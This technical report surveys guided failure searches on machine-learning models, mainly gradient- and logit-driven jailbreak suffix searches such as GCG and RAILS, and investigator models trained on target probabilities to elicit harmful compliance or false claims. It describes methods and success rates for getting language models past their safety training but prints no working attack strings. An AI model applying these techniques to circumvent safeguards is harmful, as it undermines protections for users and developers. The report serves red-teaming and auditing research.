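# Using a target model's own signals to steer the search for its failures

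## What a guided failure search is and what each level of access provides

A guided failure search is an automated way of testing a machine-learning model, called the target model, that uses numbers computed by the model itself to help choose the next input. The failure might be a dangerous instruction, a lie, a misread road scene, or any other behaviour that the developers meant to rule out. The main alternative is black-box red-teaming, where an auditor attacks the target, sees only its responses, and uses them to adjust the next attempt. Both approaches look for failures too rare to turn up in ordinary testing, so nearly every attempt finds none. An important difference between the approaches is how much the auditor learns from these unsuccessful attempts.

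### The search loop

All these methods repeat four steps: propose an input, run the target on it, measure the result, and use the measurement to choose the next input. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar four-step loop behind attacks on language models that otherwise have little in common. Some attackers follow gradients, some use reinforcement learning to train a second model to write better prompts, and others evolve prompts by mutation. People who write prompts by hand follow the same loop, measuring each result by reading it.

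A guided search uses measurements both to steer toward failures and to determine, at the end, whether one occurred. For the final decision, a judge reads the target's response and rules on whether it is a failure. The judge can be a person, a program or another model. For steering, the search often uses a surrogate objective, which is a measurement that is easier to compute or smoother than the judge's ruling. One example is the probability that the target begins its reply with a particular compliant sentence. Researchers hope that prompts that make this sentence likely also make the real failure likely.

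Researchers usually report the outcome as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a stated judge counts as successful. A great deal hangs on the judge. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, gave identical outputs to eight automated judges drawn from the red-teaming literature. On the same 520 replies from Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, one classifier put the success rate at 1.9% and another at 7.7%. A human annotator put it at 5.0%. The low-scoring classifier mostly missed fake news and fake reviews. The high-scoring one flagged 34 replies that the annotator had cleared, and 32 of those were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. Across the 1,040 replies from this model and an older one, the eight judges were unanimous on 928, but 39 of the annotator's 48 successes lay among the other 112. The judges agreed on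 the easy cases and split where the failures were. (The labels come from one person, so they are a reference point and not the truth.)

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that, in its human audit, leading model judges on average did no better than chance on the kind of output that attacks produce, so some reported gains in attack strength may be due to judge error. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons use success rates that do not measure the same thing.

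Even with a perfect judge, a search's success rate is different from the model's propensity, which is how often it shows a behaviour under a stated distribution of inputs. A search selects inputs because they make the model fail, so its success rate can approach 100% on a model that almost never fails in ordinary use. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, adds that an attack that succeeds 90% of the time against both safe and unsafe models gives no evidence about whether the tested model is safe.

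### What each level of access adds

An auditor who sees only text learns just whether each rollout (one sampled response) is a failure. A judge that grades on a scale gives a little more information, but it can grade only what the target wrote. Suppose a specific bad response has probability 1 in 10,000 under prompt A and 1 in 1,000,000 under prompt B. A hundred samples have about a 1% chance of containing it under A and about a 0.01% chance under B. The auditor will almost certainly not see it under either prompt, and so will have no reason to prefer one over the other.

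By Kaur's formula for the weight of a clean result, the auditor has learned very little. The formula divides the chance of a clean trial at the higher failure rate by the chance at the lower rate, then raises the ratio to the number of trials. Here that gives (0.9999 / 0.999999)^100, or about 0.99, where 1 would mean no evidence. For a 95% chance of seeing the response at least once, the auditor would need about 30,000 samples from A, or about 3 million from B. Sampling becomes hopeless at still smaller probabilities. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that the observed rate is then almost always zero, whether the true rate is 10^-10 or 10^-20.

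**Log-probabilities** remove this particular blindness. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The log-probability of a whole response is the sum over its tokens:

log p(response | prompt) = log p(token 1 | prompt) + log p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) + …

The auditor supplies the bad response and sums the log-probabilities the target assigns to its tokens, so the target never has to produce the response itself. In natural logarithms, the sum is about -9.2 for prompt A and -13.8 for prompt B. The difference of 4.6 means the response is about 100 times more likely under prompt A, and measuring it takes one run per prompt. A search can then rank two prompts that have never failed, keep the better one, and look for variations that score higher.

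*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) builds on the same contrast between a single output, which either shows the behaviour or does not, and the underlying probability, which is continuous. The paper also notes that scoring one specific response takes little compute, but that its probability may not reflect how often the target produces anything useful to a wrongdoer. Suppose prompt B draws out the same forbidden content in other words once in every fifty replies. The log-probability of the specified wording still ranks A first, which is the wrong ranking for the auditor's purposes. A hundred ordinary samples from B would probably have included the forbidden content. The surrogate objective can detect rarer outputs than sampling can, but only for the response someone has specified.

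Some providers return scores for only the top few tokens at each step, according to *Diff Mining* (2026), a method for comparing a model with its fine-tuned copy. If the bad response starts with a token outside that list, the auditor gets no score for that token.

**Logits** are the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities. If z_i is the logit of token i, then p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_k exp(z_k), so log p_i - log p_j = z_i - z_j. Logits therefore add no information to log-probabilities when comparing two candidate tokens at the same position. Comparing a token's logit between prompts can be misleading, because the token can become less likely even as its logit rises, if other tokens' logits rise more.

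**Gradients** change both the choosing step and the measuring step. A gradient is the rate at which a loss or score changes as an input or weight changes. Wu and Hilton use it to estimate how far the logit of an unwanted token would move if a different token took a given place in the prompt. Their small models have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, so a 20-token prompt has nearly a million possible single-token swaps. Testing them all would take a separate run for each swap, but one backward pass through the network gives a rough estimate for every swap. Gradient-guided token search uses these estimates to rewrite a prompt piece by piece.

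The estimate is linear, so it goes wrong when tokens interact, for example when the unwanted output is likely only if the last two tokens of the prompt match. Nasr and colleagues still call gradient attacks on language models unreliable, because a small change in wording can change behaviour greatly and unpredictably. They generally recommend searching over text directly.

**Activations**, the intermediate values inside the network, give an auditor something to measure besides the output. How much they add depends on what the auditor wants to know. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small networks, called probes, to tell lies from honest replies in four open language models. The probes were given first the reply text, then also log-probabilities, then also hidden layers. Each probe was scored by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random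 lie above a random honest reply, where 0.5 is random guessing. The hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13 on average, and each additional layer added 0.01 or less. A probe with that one layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, while a probe with no hidden layers and 3,000 transcripts scored 0.90.

Internal access hardly helped when the same researchers estimated how differently a classifier treats two groups, because that difference is defined on the classifier's outputs. Their experiments concern detection and involve no search, so they apply only to the measuring step. They are still evidence against the assumption that deeper access always improves measurement.

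### What "grey-box" means

Papers use the names for these levels inconsistently. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) uses "grey-box" for access to output probabilities as well as text, and *Diff Mining* uses it in much the same way. Nasr and colleagues classify access to logits as black-box. *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a grey-box attacker as one who can observe the model's responses, which most others would call black-box.

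Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, use the term more broadly, to include activations and custom fine-tuning. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for access to logs, system prompts and records of tool use, but not the weights.

In this report, a black-box search has access only to the target's responses, though a separate judge may score them. A grey-box search can also use the target's numerical outputs, such as logits or log-probabilities, but not its weights. A white-box search can also use weights, gradients or activations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that outside auditors often get only black-box access.

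### Origins in software testing

The vocabulary and the loop both come from fuzzing, the practice of repeatedly running a program on odd or malformed inputs to see what breaks. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) traces the word to 1990, when Miller and colleagues used it for a program that did black-box testing by feeding streams of random characters to other programs. White-box fuzzers later analyzed the program's internal logic, which took a lot of computation. Grey-box fuzzers such as AFL used less computation, collecting only a little information from each run, typically which parts of the code the input had exercised. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps any input that reaches new code and mutates it further, even if the input caused no failure. Failures were easy to identify for early fuzzers, because they only had to detect whether the program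 had crashed.

Code coverage is nearly useless for a neural network, which executes much the same instructions whatever the input. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found in *DeepXplore* that for most of the systems they tested, a single random input reached 100% of the code but activated under 10% of the neurons. They proposed neuron coverage instead, which is the share of neurons that a set of tests pushes above a threshold. DeepXplore used gradients to alter an input so that it both activated new neurons and made several models trained for the same task disagree. Disagreement replaced a separate check for correctness, since if one driving model turns left and the others turn right, at least one is probably wrong. DeepXplore found thousands of errors in 15 models. For example, one driving model steered correctly on an image but steered into the guardrail on a slightly darker copy.

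*TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) adopted the fuzzing loop more directly. It counted an input as new coverage if its activations were far enough from any seen before. On a digit classifier with a deliberately unsafe calculation, in all ten runs it found an input that caused a numerical error, while random search found none in ten attempts of 100,000 samples each. On a small language model trained on Shakespeare, 24 hours of guided search produced six of ten forbidden words, while random search produced one.

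Coverage is now somewhat less trusted as a guide. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) reports that coverage-driven methods are less effective than gradient-based ones. The broader idea of using a model's internal numbers to direct its testing has persisted.

### Genuine failures, and failures that carry over

Every guided search has to distinguish genuine failures from artefacts of the search, the surrogate objective or the judge, a difficulty that already arose in early work on image classifiers. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) compared valid test images with invalid ones, which fall outside what the classifier was meant to handle. The invalid images scored at least as high on coverage in 72% of comparisons, so rewarding coverage does not keep a search among valid inputs.

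In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) used a digit classifier's confidence scores to steer an image generator towards misclassified digits. Human reviewers accepted 11 of 25 images as valid digits when the search had no constraint to keep images typical, and 20 when it had a moderate one. Searches for language model failures produce other artefacts too, including responses that the judge misclassifies.

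The other difficulty is that a failure found in one version of a model may not occur in another. Developers retrain, fine-tune and compress their models, so an audit is of limited use if its findings don't apply to the next version. Odena and Goodfellow showed that even a small change can matter. They cut the precision of a classifier's numbers from 32 bits to 16, and the two copies agreed on all 10,000 standard test images. But for 70% of the images it started from, their fuzzer found a nearby image on which the copies disagreed, guided only by the 32-bit copy's activations. Because the fuzzer was searching for disagreements, this figure does not estimate how often failures in one version disappear in another in general.

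A signal specific to one model could make both difficulties worse. Gradients and activations depend on that model's weights, so a search that follows them may settle on a quirk of those weights, where the surrogate objective is high but the behaviour the auditor cares about is absent or fragile. Someone without the same access can rerun the prompt but cannot recompute the signal, which makes it harder to work out why the search chose that prompt. The quirk may also disappear in the next version of the model, because its weights are different.

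Goyal and colleagues found a similar pattern across kinds of lie, using unchanged models. With full access and the most data, their probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on new kinds. On one new kind, the probes scored highest when they had log-probabilities and modestly lower once hidden layers were added.

The signal may also lead to a weakness that every version shares because all of them learned it from much the same data. In that case, private access only speeds up the discovery of a prompt that a longer black-box search could have found, and the prompt should work unchanged on the other versions.

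## Rewriting a prompt token by token with gradients or logits

The most direct guided searches edit the prompt itself, replacing one token at a time and keeping the replacements that make a chosen response more likely. White-box versions use gradients to pick the replacements, while grey-box versions use only logits. The resulting prompts often contain strings of word fragments that no person would type.

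### The loss

The usual surrogate objective is the negative log-probability of a chosen output given the prompt:

L(prompt) = -log p(output | prompt)

A lower loss means a more likely output, and a drop of 0.69 doubles its probability.

The auditor has to choose a target output to put into the formula. A complete forbidden response would tie the search to one wording and one request. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) instead used the opening of a compliant reply, reasoning that a model that has begun to comply will probably continue. They had this opening repeat the original request rather than use a single agreeable word as the target. A search could produce that word by adding text that changes the subject, such as a request for a joke, and the model would then be agreeing to the wrong thing.

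### Estimating the changes, then measuring them

Tokens are discrete, so a search cannot nudge one slightly and watch the loss move. The way around this is to write each token as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry per vocabulary item, all zeros except for a 1 at the token in use. The network's arithmetic works just as well on fractional entries, so the loss has a gradient with respect to this vector even though no real prompt contains half a token. Call the gradient at one position g. Swapping token a for token b removes 1 from entry a and adds 1 to entry b, so to a first approximation

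estimated change in loss = g_b - g_a

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used this estimate to attack text classifiers. A single backward pass supplies it for every possible swap.

A gradient describes the effect of very small changes, but swapping a token jumps from one point to another in the network's embedding space. The estimated benefit of a swap grows with both the length of the jump and how closely it follows the downhill direction. *TAO-Attack* (2026) points out that a distant token can therefore outrank one that lies in a better direction. In that paper's own ablations, putting direction first raised success rates and reduced the number of steps.

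Suppose the search is considering three swaps:

| Swap | Estimated change in loss | True change in loss | Output's probability multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | -0.8 | +0.2 | 0.82 |
| B | -0.5 | -0.6 | 1.82 |
| C | +0.1 | 0.0 | 1.00 |

A search that relied on the estimates alone would choose A and make the output less likely. A more careful search shortlists A and B, runs the model on both, and chooses B. This takes two extra forward passes. Leaving out C does no harm here, but if C's true change had been -2.0, the search would have missed the best of the three swaps, because it can correct the estimates only for swaps on the shortlist.

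### From HotFlip to ARCA

HotFlip added up the estimated gains of successive edits and had no second step. It recomputed the gradient after each edit and kept several partly edited texts as candidates. On a classifier that read news articles character by character, it caused errors with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of the articles, while changing at most a tenth of the characters. Changing a single letter in a story about the centenary of Soweto switched the predicted topic from world news to science and technology. Random character changes were much less effective.

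Ebrahimi's team also checked whether the edits had changed what the articles meant. Crowd workers classified the original articles with a median accuracy of 87.5% and the altered ones with 85.7%, so most of the classifier's errors on the altered articles were genuine. Swapping whole words was harder, and under rules meant to preserve a sentence's meaning, the method produced only 41 adversarial examples with one or two swaps, 2% of the test sentences that the classifier had got right.

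In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for short sequences that would cause the same error on any input. They averaged the gradient over a batch of inputs, used it to pick the top candidates at each position, and measured each candidate's true loss before choosing. Measuring more candidates greatly improved the results. Adding three words to the start of positive film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%.

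Their clearest result concerns models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. Adding the single word "nobody" made one model label 99.43% of the sentences that did follow as contradictions. In the training data, "nobody" was the word most strongly associated with the contradiction label. When the researchers picked words from those statistics alone, with no search, three of them each cut accuracy on the same sentences to below 4%. So the gradient had led to a genuine weakness, but one that anybody with the training data could have found without the model. (Triggers for reading-comprehension models did not reduce to word associations so neatly.)

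Most of these searches require the auditor to specify the wrong answer in advance. Auditors often know what kind of failure worries them without knowing how the model would word it. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, dealt with this by searching over the prompt x and the output o together:

maximise φ(x, o) + λ log p(o | x)

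Here φ scores how well the prompt and output fit a description, such as "harmless prompt, toxic output". The second term favours outputs that the model would write, and λ sets its weight. The algorithm, ARCA, updates one token at a time in either the prompt or the output.

The gradient of log p(o | x) at an output token reflects that token's effect on later tokens, but not how likely the model was to write the token itself, so it is zero at the last output token. ARCA computes the missing part exactly, since one forward pass gives the probability of every possible token at that position. It estimates the effect on later tokens from gradients averaged over several random tokens, then computes the true objective for the best-ranked candidates.

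Jones's team tested ARCA on GPT-2 and GPT-J, two early language models with 762 million and 6 billion parameters and no safety training. In the first test, each method searched for prompts that the model would complete with a given toxic comment. For three-token comments, every method failed more often than it succeeded, perhaps because some comments have no such prompt. Among the comments for which at least one run of any method found a prompt, ARCA succeeded 58% of the time on GPT-2, compared with 29% for AutoPrompt, an earlier gradient method, and 4% for GBDA, which replaces tokens with continuous probabilities during the search. When the target outputs were the names of the 100 US senators, ARCA beat AutoPrompt by 72% to 58% on GPT-2 and by 58% to 50% on GPT-J. When the search had to find both a non-toxic prompt and a toxic output, ARCA succeeded regularly and AutoPrompt never did.

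These results are historical and come from small models and outputs a few tokens long, but one difficulty the researchers met remains more relevant. When they used a neural toxicity classifier in φ, the search returned text that fooled the classifier without showing the behaviour they were after. They replaced the classifier with a cruder score that adds up the toxicity of individual tokens. Many of the prompts were also gibberish until the researchers added a term for natural-sounding text and held the opening words fixed.

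### GCG and its cost

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou's team introduced in 2023, is still the usual baseline. It leaves the user's request unchanged and optimises a suffix of tokens added after it. Each step uses the gradient to shortlist replacements at every position in the suffix, measures the true loss for a random sample from the shortlist, and makes the best swap in the sample. AutoPrompt works in much the same way but picks one position first and measures only swaps there.

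That small difference greatly improved the results. With the same number of measurements per step, GCG made Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, produce 88 of 100 harmful strings, compared with 25 for AutoPrompt. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG produced 57 and AutoPrompt 3. Only exact matches counted, so these results do not depend on a judge, unlike GCG's better-known success rates on harmful requests.

A standard run optimises a 20-token suffix over 500 steps. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each step has 640,000 possible swaps. The search uses the gradient to shortlist 256 tokens for each position, or 5,120 swaps, which excludes more than 99% of the possible swaps without measuring them. It then measures 512 of the shortlisted swaps, about a tenth. Over the whole run, it scores 256,000 prompts and makes 500 backward passes.

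A search over tokens can also produce a failure that no user could trigger, because the same text can often be split into tokens in more than one way. When someone types the text of a sequence the search found, the tokenizer may split it differently, and the effect may disappear. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, reject any swap if the resulting tokens change when converted to text and back. GCG still did poorly in their tests on models that operate software tools, which they attribute to unstable optimisation at reasonable compute budgets.

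Later variants have changed the target text, the starting suffix, or the position of the new tokens, according to a short survey in *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026).

### Searching without the gradient

If the measuring step corrects the estimates, a search might do almost as well without them. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *TROPT*, gave 14 search algorithms the same amount of computation on four open models and ranked them by the lowest loss each reached. GCG's average rank was about 4.5. PAL, a variant that samples its candidates slightly differently, averaged about 3. RAL, which is PAL with random numbers in place of the gradient, averaged about 5. Differences in average rank above 1.48 were statistically significant.

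RAL therefore did as well as GCG and clearly worse than PAL. The comparison between PAL and RAL is cleaner because they differ only in the gradient, and it shows that the gradient helps. But small changes to the sampling gave PAL nearly as large a lead over GCG. HotFlip came last by a significant margin, as one might expect of a method that relies on unmeasured estimates. Ben-Tov and Sharif call RAL black-box, but it reads the target's logits, so it is grey-box in the terms used here.

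*Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) reports a similar result with a method called RAILS. At each step, RAILS makes about a thousand random changes to the current suffix, computes the loss of each from the logits, and moves to the one with the lowest loss. In a comparison on Llama-2-7B with 250,000 evaluations and a 20-token suffix, the basic version of RAILS succeeded on 42% of requests (±4 points) and GCG on 45% (±5 points).

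The full version of RAILS also changes the loss. The ordinary loss scores each target token as though the model had already written the ones before it. For example, with a four-token target, the model might give the first token a probability of 0.1 and the other three 0.99 each under prompt P, but give all four 0.55 under prompt Q. The ordinary loss is 2.33 for P and 2.39 for Q, so a search that minimizes it would choose P. But if the model always writes its most likely token, it will produce the whole target under Q. Under P it will probably start with a different token, and the high probabilities of the other three won't help.

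RAILS adds a second loss. Once the model's most likely token differs from the target token, every later target token adds a large constant C to this loss, whatever its probability. P now scores about 2.30 + 3C and Q still scores 2.39, so Q's loss is much lower. RAILS uses a weighted average of the two losses. The second loss suits a target model that always writes its most likely token. If the model samples its replies instead, P and Q are about equally good, with a 9.7% and a 9.2% chance of producing the full target, and the ordinary loss ranks them correctly.

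RAILS needs no gradients, so it can also score the same text on several models with different tokenizers, which helps when searching for prompts that work on more than one model.

### Predicting the gradient

Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, predict the gradient instead of computing it with a backward pass. They ran ordinary GCG on 80 requests, recorded the hidden activations and true gradients, and fitted a linear formula that predicts the gradients from the activations. During an attack, the search uses the predicted gradient to shortlist token substitutions, then measures their true losses, as in ordinary GCG. The method needs hidden activations, so it is still white-box.

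They compared it with exact gradients and with random suffixes on HarmBench and JailbreakBench, two standard sets of harmful requests. The success rates, in percent, were:

| Target and test set | Random suffix | Exact gradient | Predicted gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 5.9 | 49.4 | 50.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, JailbreakBench | 1.0 | 60.0 | 69.0 |
| Llama-2-7B, HarmBench | 8.1 | 17.2 | 19.4 |
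| Llama-2-7B, JailbreakBench | 6.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |

The confidence intervals for exact and predicted gradients overlap in every row, and the predicted version produced successes at least twice as fast. Both rarely succeeded against Qwen3-4B, a newer model, with success rates of 5.0% and 4.4% on HarmBench and zero on JailbreakBench. The runs lasted only 25 steps, a twentieth of the usual number.

The random suffixes in this test are a weak baseline. Each is drawn once at random, without measuring losses or selecting among candidates, so beating them shows that the search as a whole works but not that the gradient matters. Ciosek's team acknowledge that this baseline is not GCG with random proposals. RAL is much closer to that.

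In a second experiment in the same paper, the attack adjusted the model's input embeddings directly, following the gradient without measuring a shortlist of candidates. On Qwen2.5-3B and HarmBench, a ten-step attack succeeded 72.1% of the time with exact gradients and 18.7% with predicted ones. This gap would fit the explanation that rough gradients are good enough in the shortlist attack because measuring the candidates makes up for a poor estimate, though the two attacks also differ in other ways.

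The prediction formula is specific to one model, one layer and one kind of target, so anyone auditing a series of models may have to refit it after an update. The prompts it helps find are ordinary text and can be tried on any version.

### When the lowest loss is not the best prompt

All these searches move towards lower loss, but reporting only the prompt with the lowest loss can discard the only one that works, as Neyroud and Corley (2026) found in *GCG Attack on a Diffusion LLM*. Their target was LLaDA, a diffusion language model, which fills in many masked positions of a reply at once instead of writing from left to right. In one example, they list ten edited versions of a harmful request. LLaDA refused the version with the lowest loss, 24.63, and the only version that succeeded had the third highest, 31.26.

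Across the sample, the share of attacks that found a working prompt at some point was 11 percentage points higher than the share that ended on one. The researchers changed their procedure to check responses during the search and stop at the first success.

The test used only 50 requests, and some of the mismatch is specific to the set-up. A diffusion model's loss is an average over random maskings, so each measurement is noisy. The most successful attacks also edited the words of the request, which can change its meaning. The target was a base model not trained to follow instructions, and it often replied with repetition or nonsense.

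Models that write from left to right have the same problem for other reasons. A model can write the compliant opening and then refuse, which gives a low loss but no failure. It can also comply in words the loss does not measure. Long searches may make things worse by overfitting to one model. In one of Zou's runs, the loss kept falling, but success on other models peaked about halfway through and then declined.

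RAILS deals with this by saving every suffix it measures, about 600,000 in a full run. At the end it picks 100 of them, 50 with the lowest losses and 50 from randomly chosen steps of the search. It runs those on the model, checks the responses with a classifier, and keeps up to 20 of the successful suffixes for the final test. Choosing all 100 by loss succeeded less often at the classifier stage, about 78% against 86% for the mixture, because the lowest-loss suffixes were often near-copies of one another.

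On Llama-2, the full method succeeded on 80% of requests and the basic version on 42%. Most of the gain came from the selection, since the rate was still 77% without the stricter loss and 78% with one final prompt instead of 20. So the 80% is not a fair comparison with GCG's 45%, because nobody read GCG's intermediate responses to choose among them. The selection doesn't depend on avoiding gradients, so GCG would probably gain from it too. *Breadth Beats Depth* does something similar, keeping suffixes from several short GCG runs and selecting among them.

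Loss is more useful for comparing methods than for comparing individual prompts. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison, ranking the 14 algorithms by loss gave nearly the same order as ranking them by harmful responses, with a correlation of 0.90. They also tested changes to the objective on Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google. Alternative loss functions brought no consistent gain, but replacing the stock compliant opening with a response from a jailbroken copy of the same model raised the median success rate on new requests by more than half. A hand-written template had the highest success rate, above 60% in every run, though most of that came from the template rather than the search.

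## Training a model to write test prompts from the target's probabilities

A token search starts from scratch on every request, and a standard GCG run scores 256,000 prompts to produce one suffix. An investigator model is a second language model that learns to write tests for the target. Once an auditor has trained it on many unwanted behaviours, it can write prompts for new ones straight away. It starts out as an ordinary language model, so its prompts usually read as sentences. During training, the target's probabilities determine which prompts are reinforced.

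### Learning to run the target in reverse

Finding a prompt that produces a given response is hard, but getting the response to a given prompt takes one run of the target. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) used this asymmetry to get training data. They recorded the target's replies to a large set of existing prompts (a million in one experiment) and fine-tuned the investigator to predict each prompt from its reply. This stage needs only text. It teaches the investigator to stay on topic (given a response about teaching strategies, it writes prompts about education), but many of its prompts don't produce the given response.

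The second stage uses log-probabilities. For each desired response y, the investigator writes several prompts, and the target's log p(y | x) shows which of any two is better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains the investigator on these pairs by maximising

log σ( β log [new(x_w | y) / old(x_w | y)] - β log [new(x_l | y) / old(x_l | y)] )

Here x_w is the better prompt and x_l the worse one. "Old" and "new" are the probabilities the investigator gives a prompt before and during the update. σ is the logistic function, and β controls how far the investigator can move from its old probabilities. Training raises the better prompt's probability relative to the worse one's. As in a token search, the comparison is useful even if neither prompt succeeds.

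Preference training tends to settle on one trick. In some runs the investigator learned to ask the target to repeat the desired response, which makes the response very likely but says little about the target. The third stage, based on the Frank-Wolfe optimisation method from 1956, repeats the preference training with a penalty on prompts that earlier rounds would have written:

reward(x) = log p(y | x) - λ log earlier(x | y)

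Suppose λ is 0.5. A request to repeat the response scores -0.5 on the first term and has a log-probability of -5 under the earlier investigators, so its reward is -0.5 + 2.5 = 2.0. An unfamiliar prompt scores -1.5 on the first term but has a log-probability of -20 under the earlier investigators, so its reward is -1.5 + 10 = 8.5. The investigator trained in the new round therefore learns to write the unfamiliar prompt. The final investigator is a mixture of the investigators from all the rounds.

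Li and colleagues measured the effect of each stage on 4,096 passages written by Llama-3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Preference training raised the average score, based on the passage's log-probability, from -1.23 to -0.92, but it cut the entropy of the prompts, a measure of their variety, from 0.90 to 0.40. The four-round mixture had a lower average score than preference training, -1.15, but a higher entropy, 1.43. The mixture's best prompt for each passage scored -0.53, against -0.62 for preference training, so an auditor who can try several prompts and keep one would prefer the mixture.

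The full objective that these stages approximate is

average log p(y | x) + β1 × entropy of the prompts - β2 × cross-entropy of the prompts under the target

The last term favours prompts to which the target assigns high probability, which keeps them fluent. When β1 and β2 are both 1, the ideal investigator samples from p(x | y), the target's distribution over the prompts that could precede the response.

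### Where the target's probabilities made a difference

Many unwanted behaviours have no fixed wording, so Li and colleagues also trained investigators on rubrics, each of which pairs a question about the response with a specified answer. One model learned to write responses that a verifier model would mark as meeting the rubric, and the investigator then learned to write prompts to elicit those responses. Training the investigator directly on the verifier's score worked significantly worse.

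For hallucinations, the researchers turned wrong answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, into 3,600 rubrics for judging whether a response supports a particular false answer. For a second test, they took 3,804 descriptions of aberrant behaviour from the DSM-5, the American manual of mental disorders. Llama-3.1 8B was both target and verifier. The table compares the first stage alone with later stages, using the best of 25 prompts for each behaviour. It also includes 50 harmful requests, which a GPT-4 judge scored.

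| Behaviour | Reversed pairs only | With later stages |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting a false claim | 81.7% | 85.2% |
| Aberrant behaviour | 75.5% | 80.7% |
| Complying with a harmful request | 42% | 98% |

The later stages added little for misconceptions and a great deal for harmful requests. An investigator that has only seen reversed pairs already gets the target to support most false claims, so there isn't much left to gain. Safety training makes compliance with harmful requests much rarer, and there the first stage fails more than half the time. (The reward for harmful requests also included a judge's score, to keep the investigator from exploiting the likelihood of a compliant opening, so the log-probabilities don't deserve all the credit.)

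The 85.2% is the search's success rate, not a measure of how prone the model is to hallucinate, and some of the successes are questionable. In one published example, the model answers a reasonable question about which cues matadors use to provoke a bull, and wrongly includes the colour of the cape. In another, the prompt is a first-person account of turning into a vampire, and the model continues it with details about vampire saliva. The verifier counts this as support for the claim that vampire bites turn people into vampires, but most readers would call it fiction.

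For the harmful requests, Li and colleagues acknowledge that their judge produces some false positives, and two of their published examples ask for only one line or sentence, which may be harmless in practice. Success is easier to judge when the target must produce an exact string. The investigator made the target produce 98.8% of 574 harmful strings word for word, though a target that repeats a sentence on request can pass this test.

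The prompts transferred well to a larger model in the same family but poorly to models outside it. Prompts from investigators trained on Llama-3.1 8B succeeded on 98% of the 50 harmful requests when used on Llama-3.3 70B. On GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, closed models from 2024, the best rates were 28% and 26%. Even some of this limited transfer may have come from jailbreaks written by people, since the first stage used WildChat, a collection of real conversations that may include them. When the researchers used a synthetic collection instead, success stayed at 100% on the original target but fell to 88% on the larger Llama, at most 8% on GPT-4o and zero on Claude.

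### The propensity bound

In the preference stage, the investigator needs a specific response to try to elicit. The propensity bound (PRBO) lets a modified copy of the target generate new responses for every prompt. Transluce, a non-profit research lab that includes several of Li's co-authors, introduced the PRBO in June 2025.

Let p be the target and q a proposal, meaning a model that shows the unwanted behaviour more readily. Let S be the judge's score, shifted so that a complete failure scores 0 and a harmless response scores far below 0, say -100. Then exp S is 1 for a complete failure and almost nothing for a harmless response, so its average over the target's responses is close to the failure rate on that prompt. This average can be rewritten as an average over the proposal's responses:

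E_p[exp S] = Σ p(y | x) exp S(x, y)

= Σ q(y | x) × [p(y | x) / q(y | x)] × exp S(x, y)

= E_q[exp(S + log p - log q)]

This is importance weighting, and it is exact if q can produce every response that p can. Jensen's inequality says that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Applying it to the last line gives

log E_p[exp S] ≥ E_q[S + log p - log q]

If q cannot produce some of p's responses, the left side can only be larger than the importance-weighted sum, so the bound still holds.

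Suppose q gives a bad response a probability of 0.5 and the target gives it 0.0001. The correction, log p - log q, is log(0.0001 / 0.5), or about -8.5. A better prompt raises the target's probability to 0.01 and leaves q's unchanged, so the correction rises to about -3.9. The investigator receives a higher reward even if the target has never produced the response.

The bound can be far below the true value. If the other half of q's responses in this example are refusals that score -100, the bound is about -53.9 for the first prompt and -51.6 for the second, while the true values are about -9.2 and -4.6. The bound still ranks the prompts correctly, but it would be useless as an estimate of the failure rate. The reward is also very noisy, because any single sample could be either a bad response or a refusal. The bound is exact only when q writes each response in proportion to p(y | x) exp S,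 which means q produces the target's failures in the same relative proportions as the target does. The bound is loose when q fails often but in wording the target would never use.

*Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) gives the reward for one sampled response as λS + log p - log q, where λ sets the weight of the judge's score S. It also describes a later version from Transluce that samples a second response from the target itself. This response needs no log p - log q correction, because the target is its own proposal. The reward is the larger of the two responses' values, minus log 2 to account for choosing between them. Responses from q guide the early search, and the target's own responses become useful once some prompts start to work.

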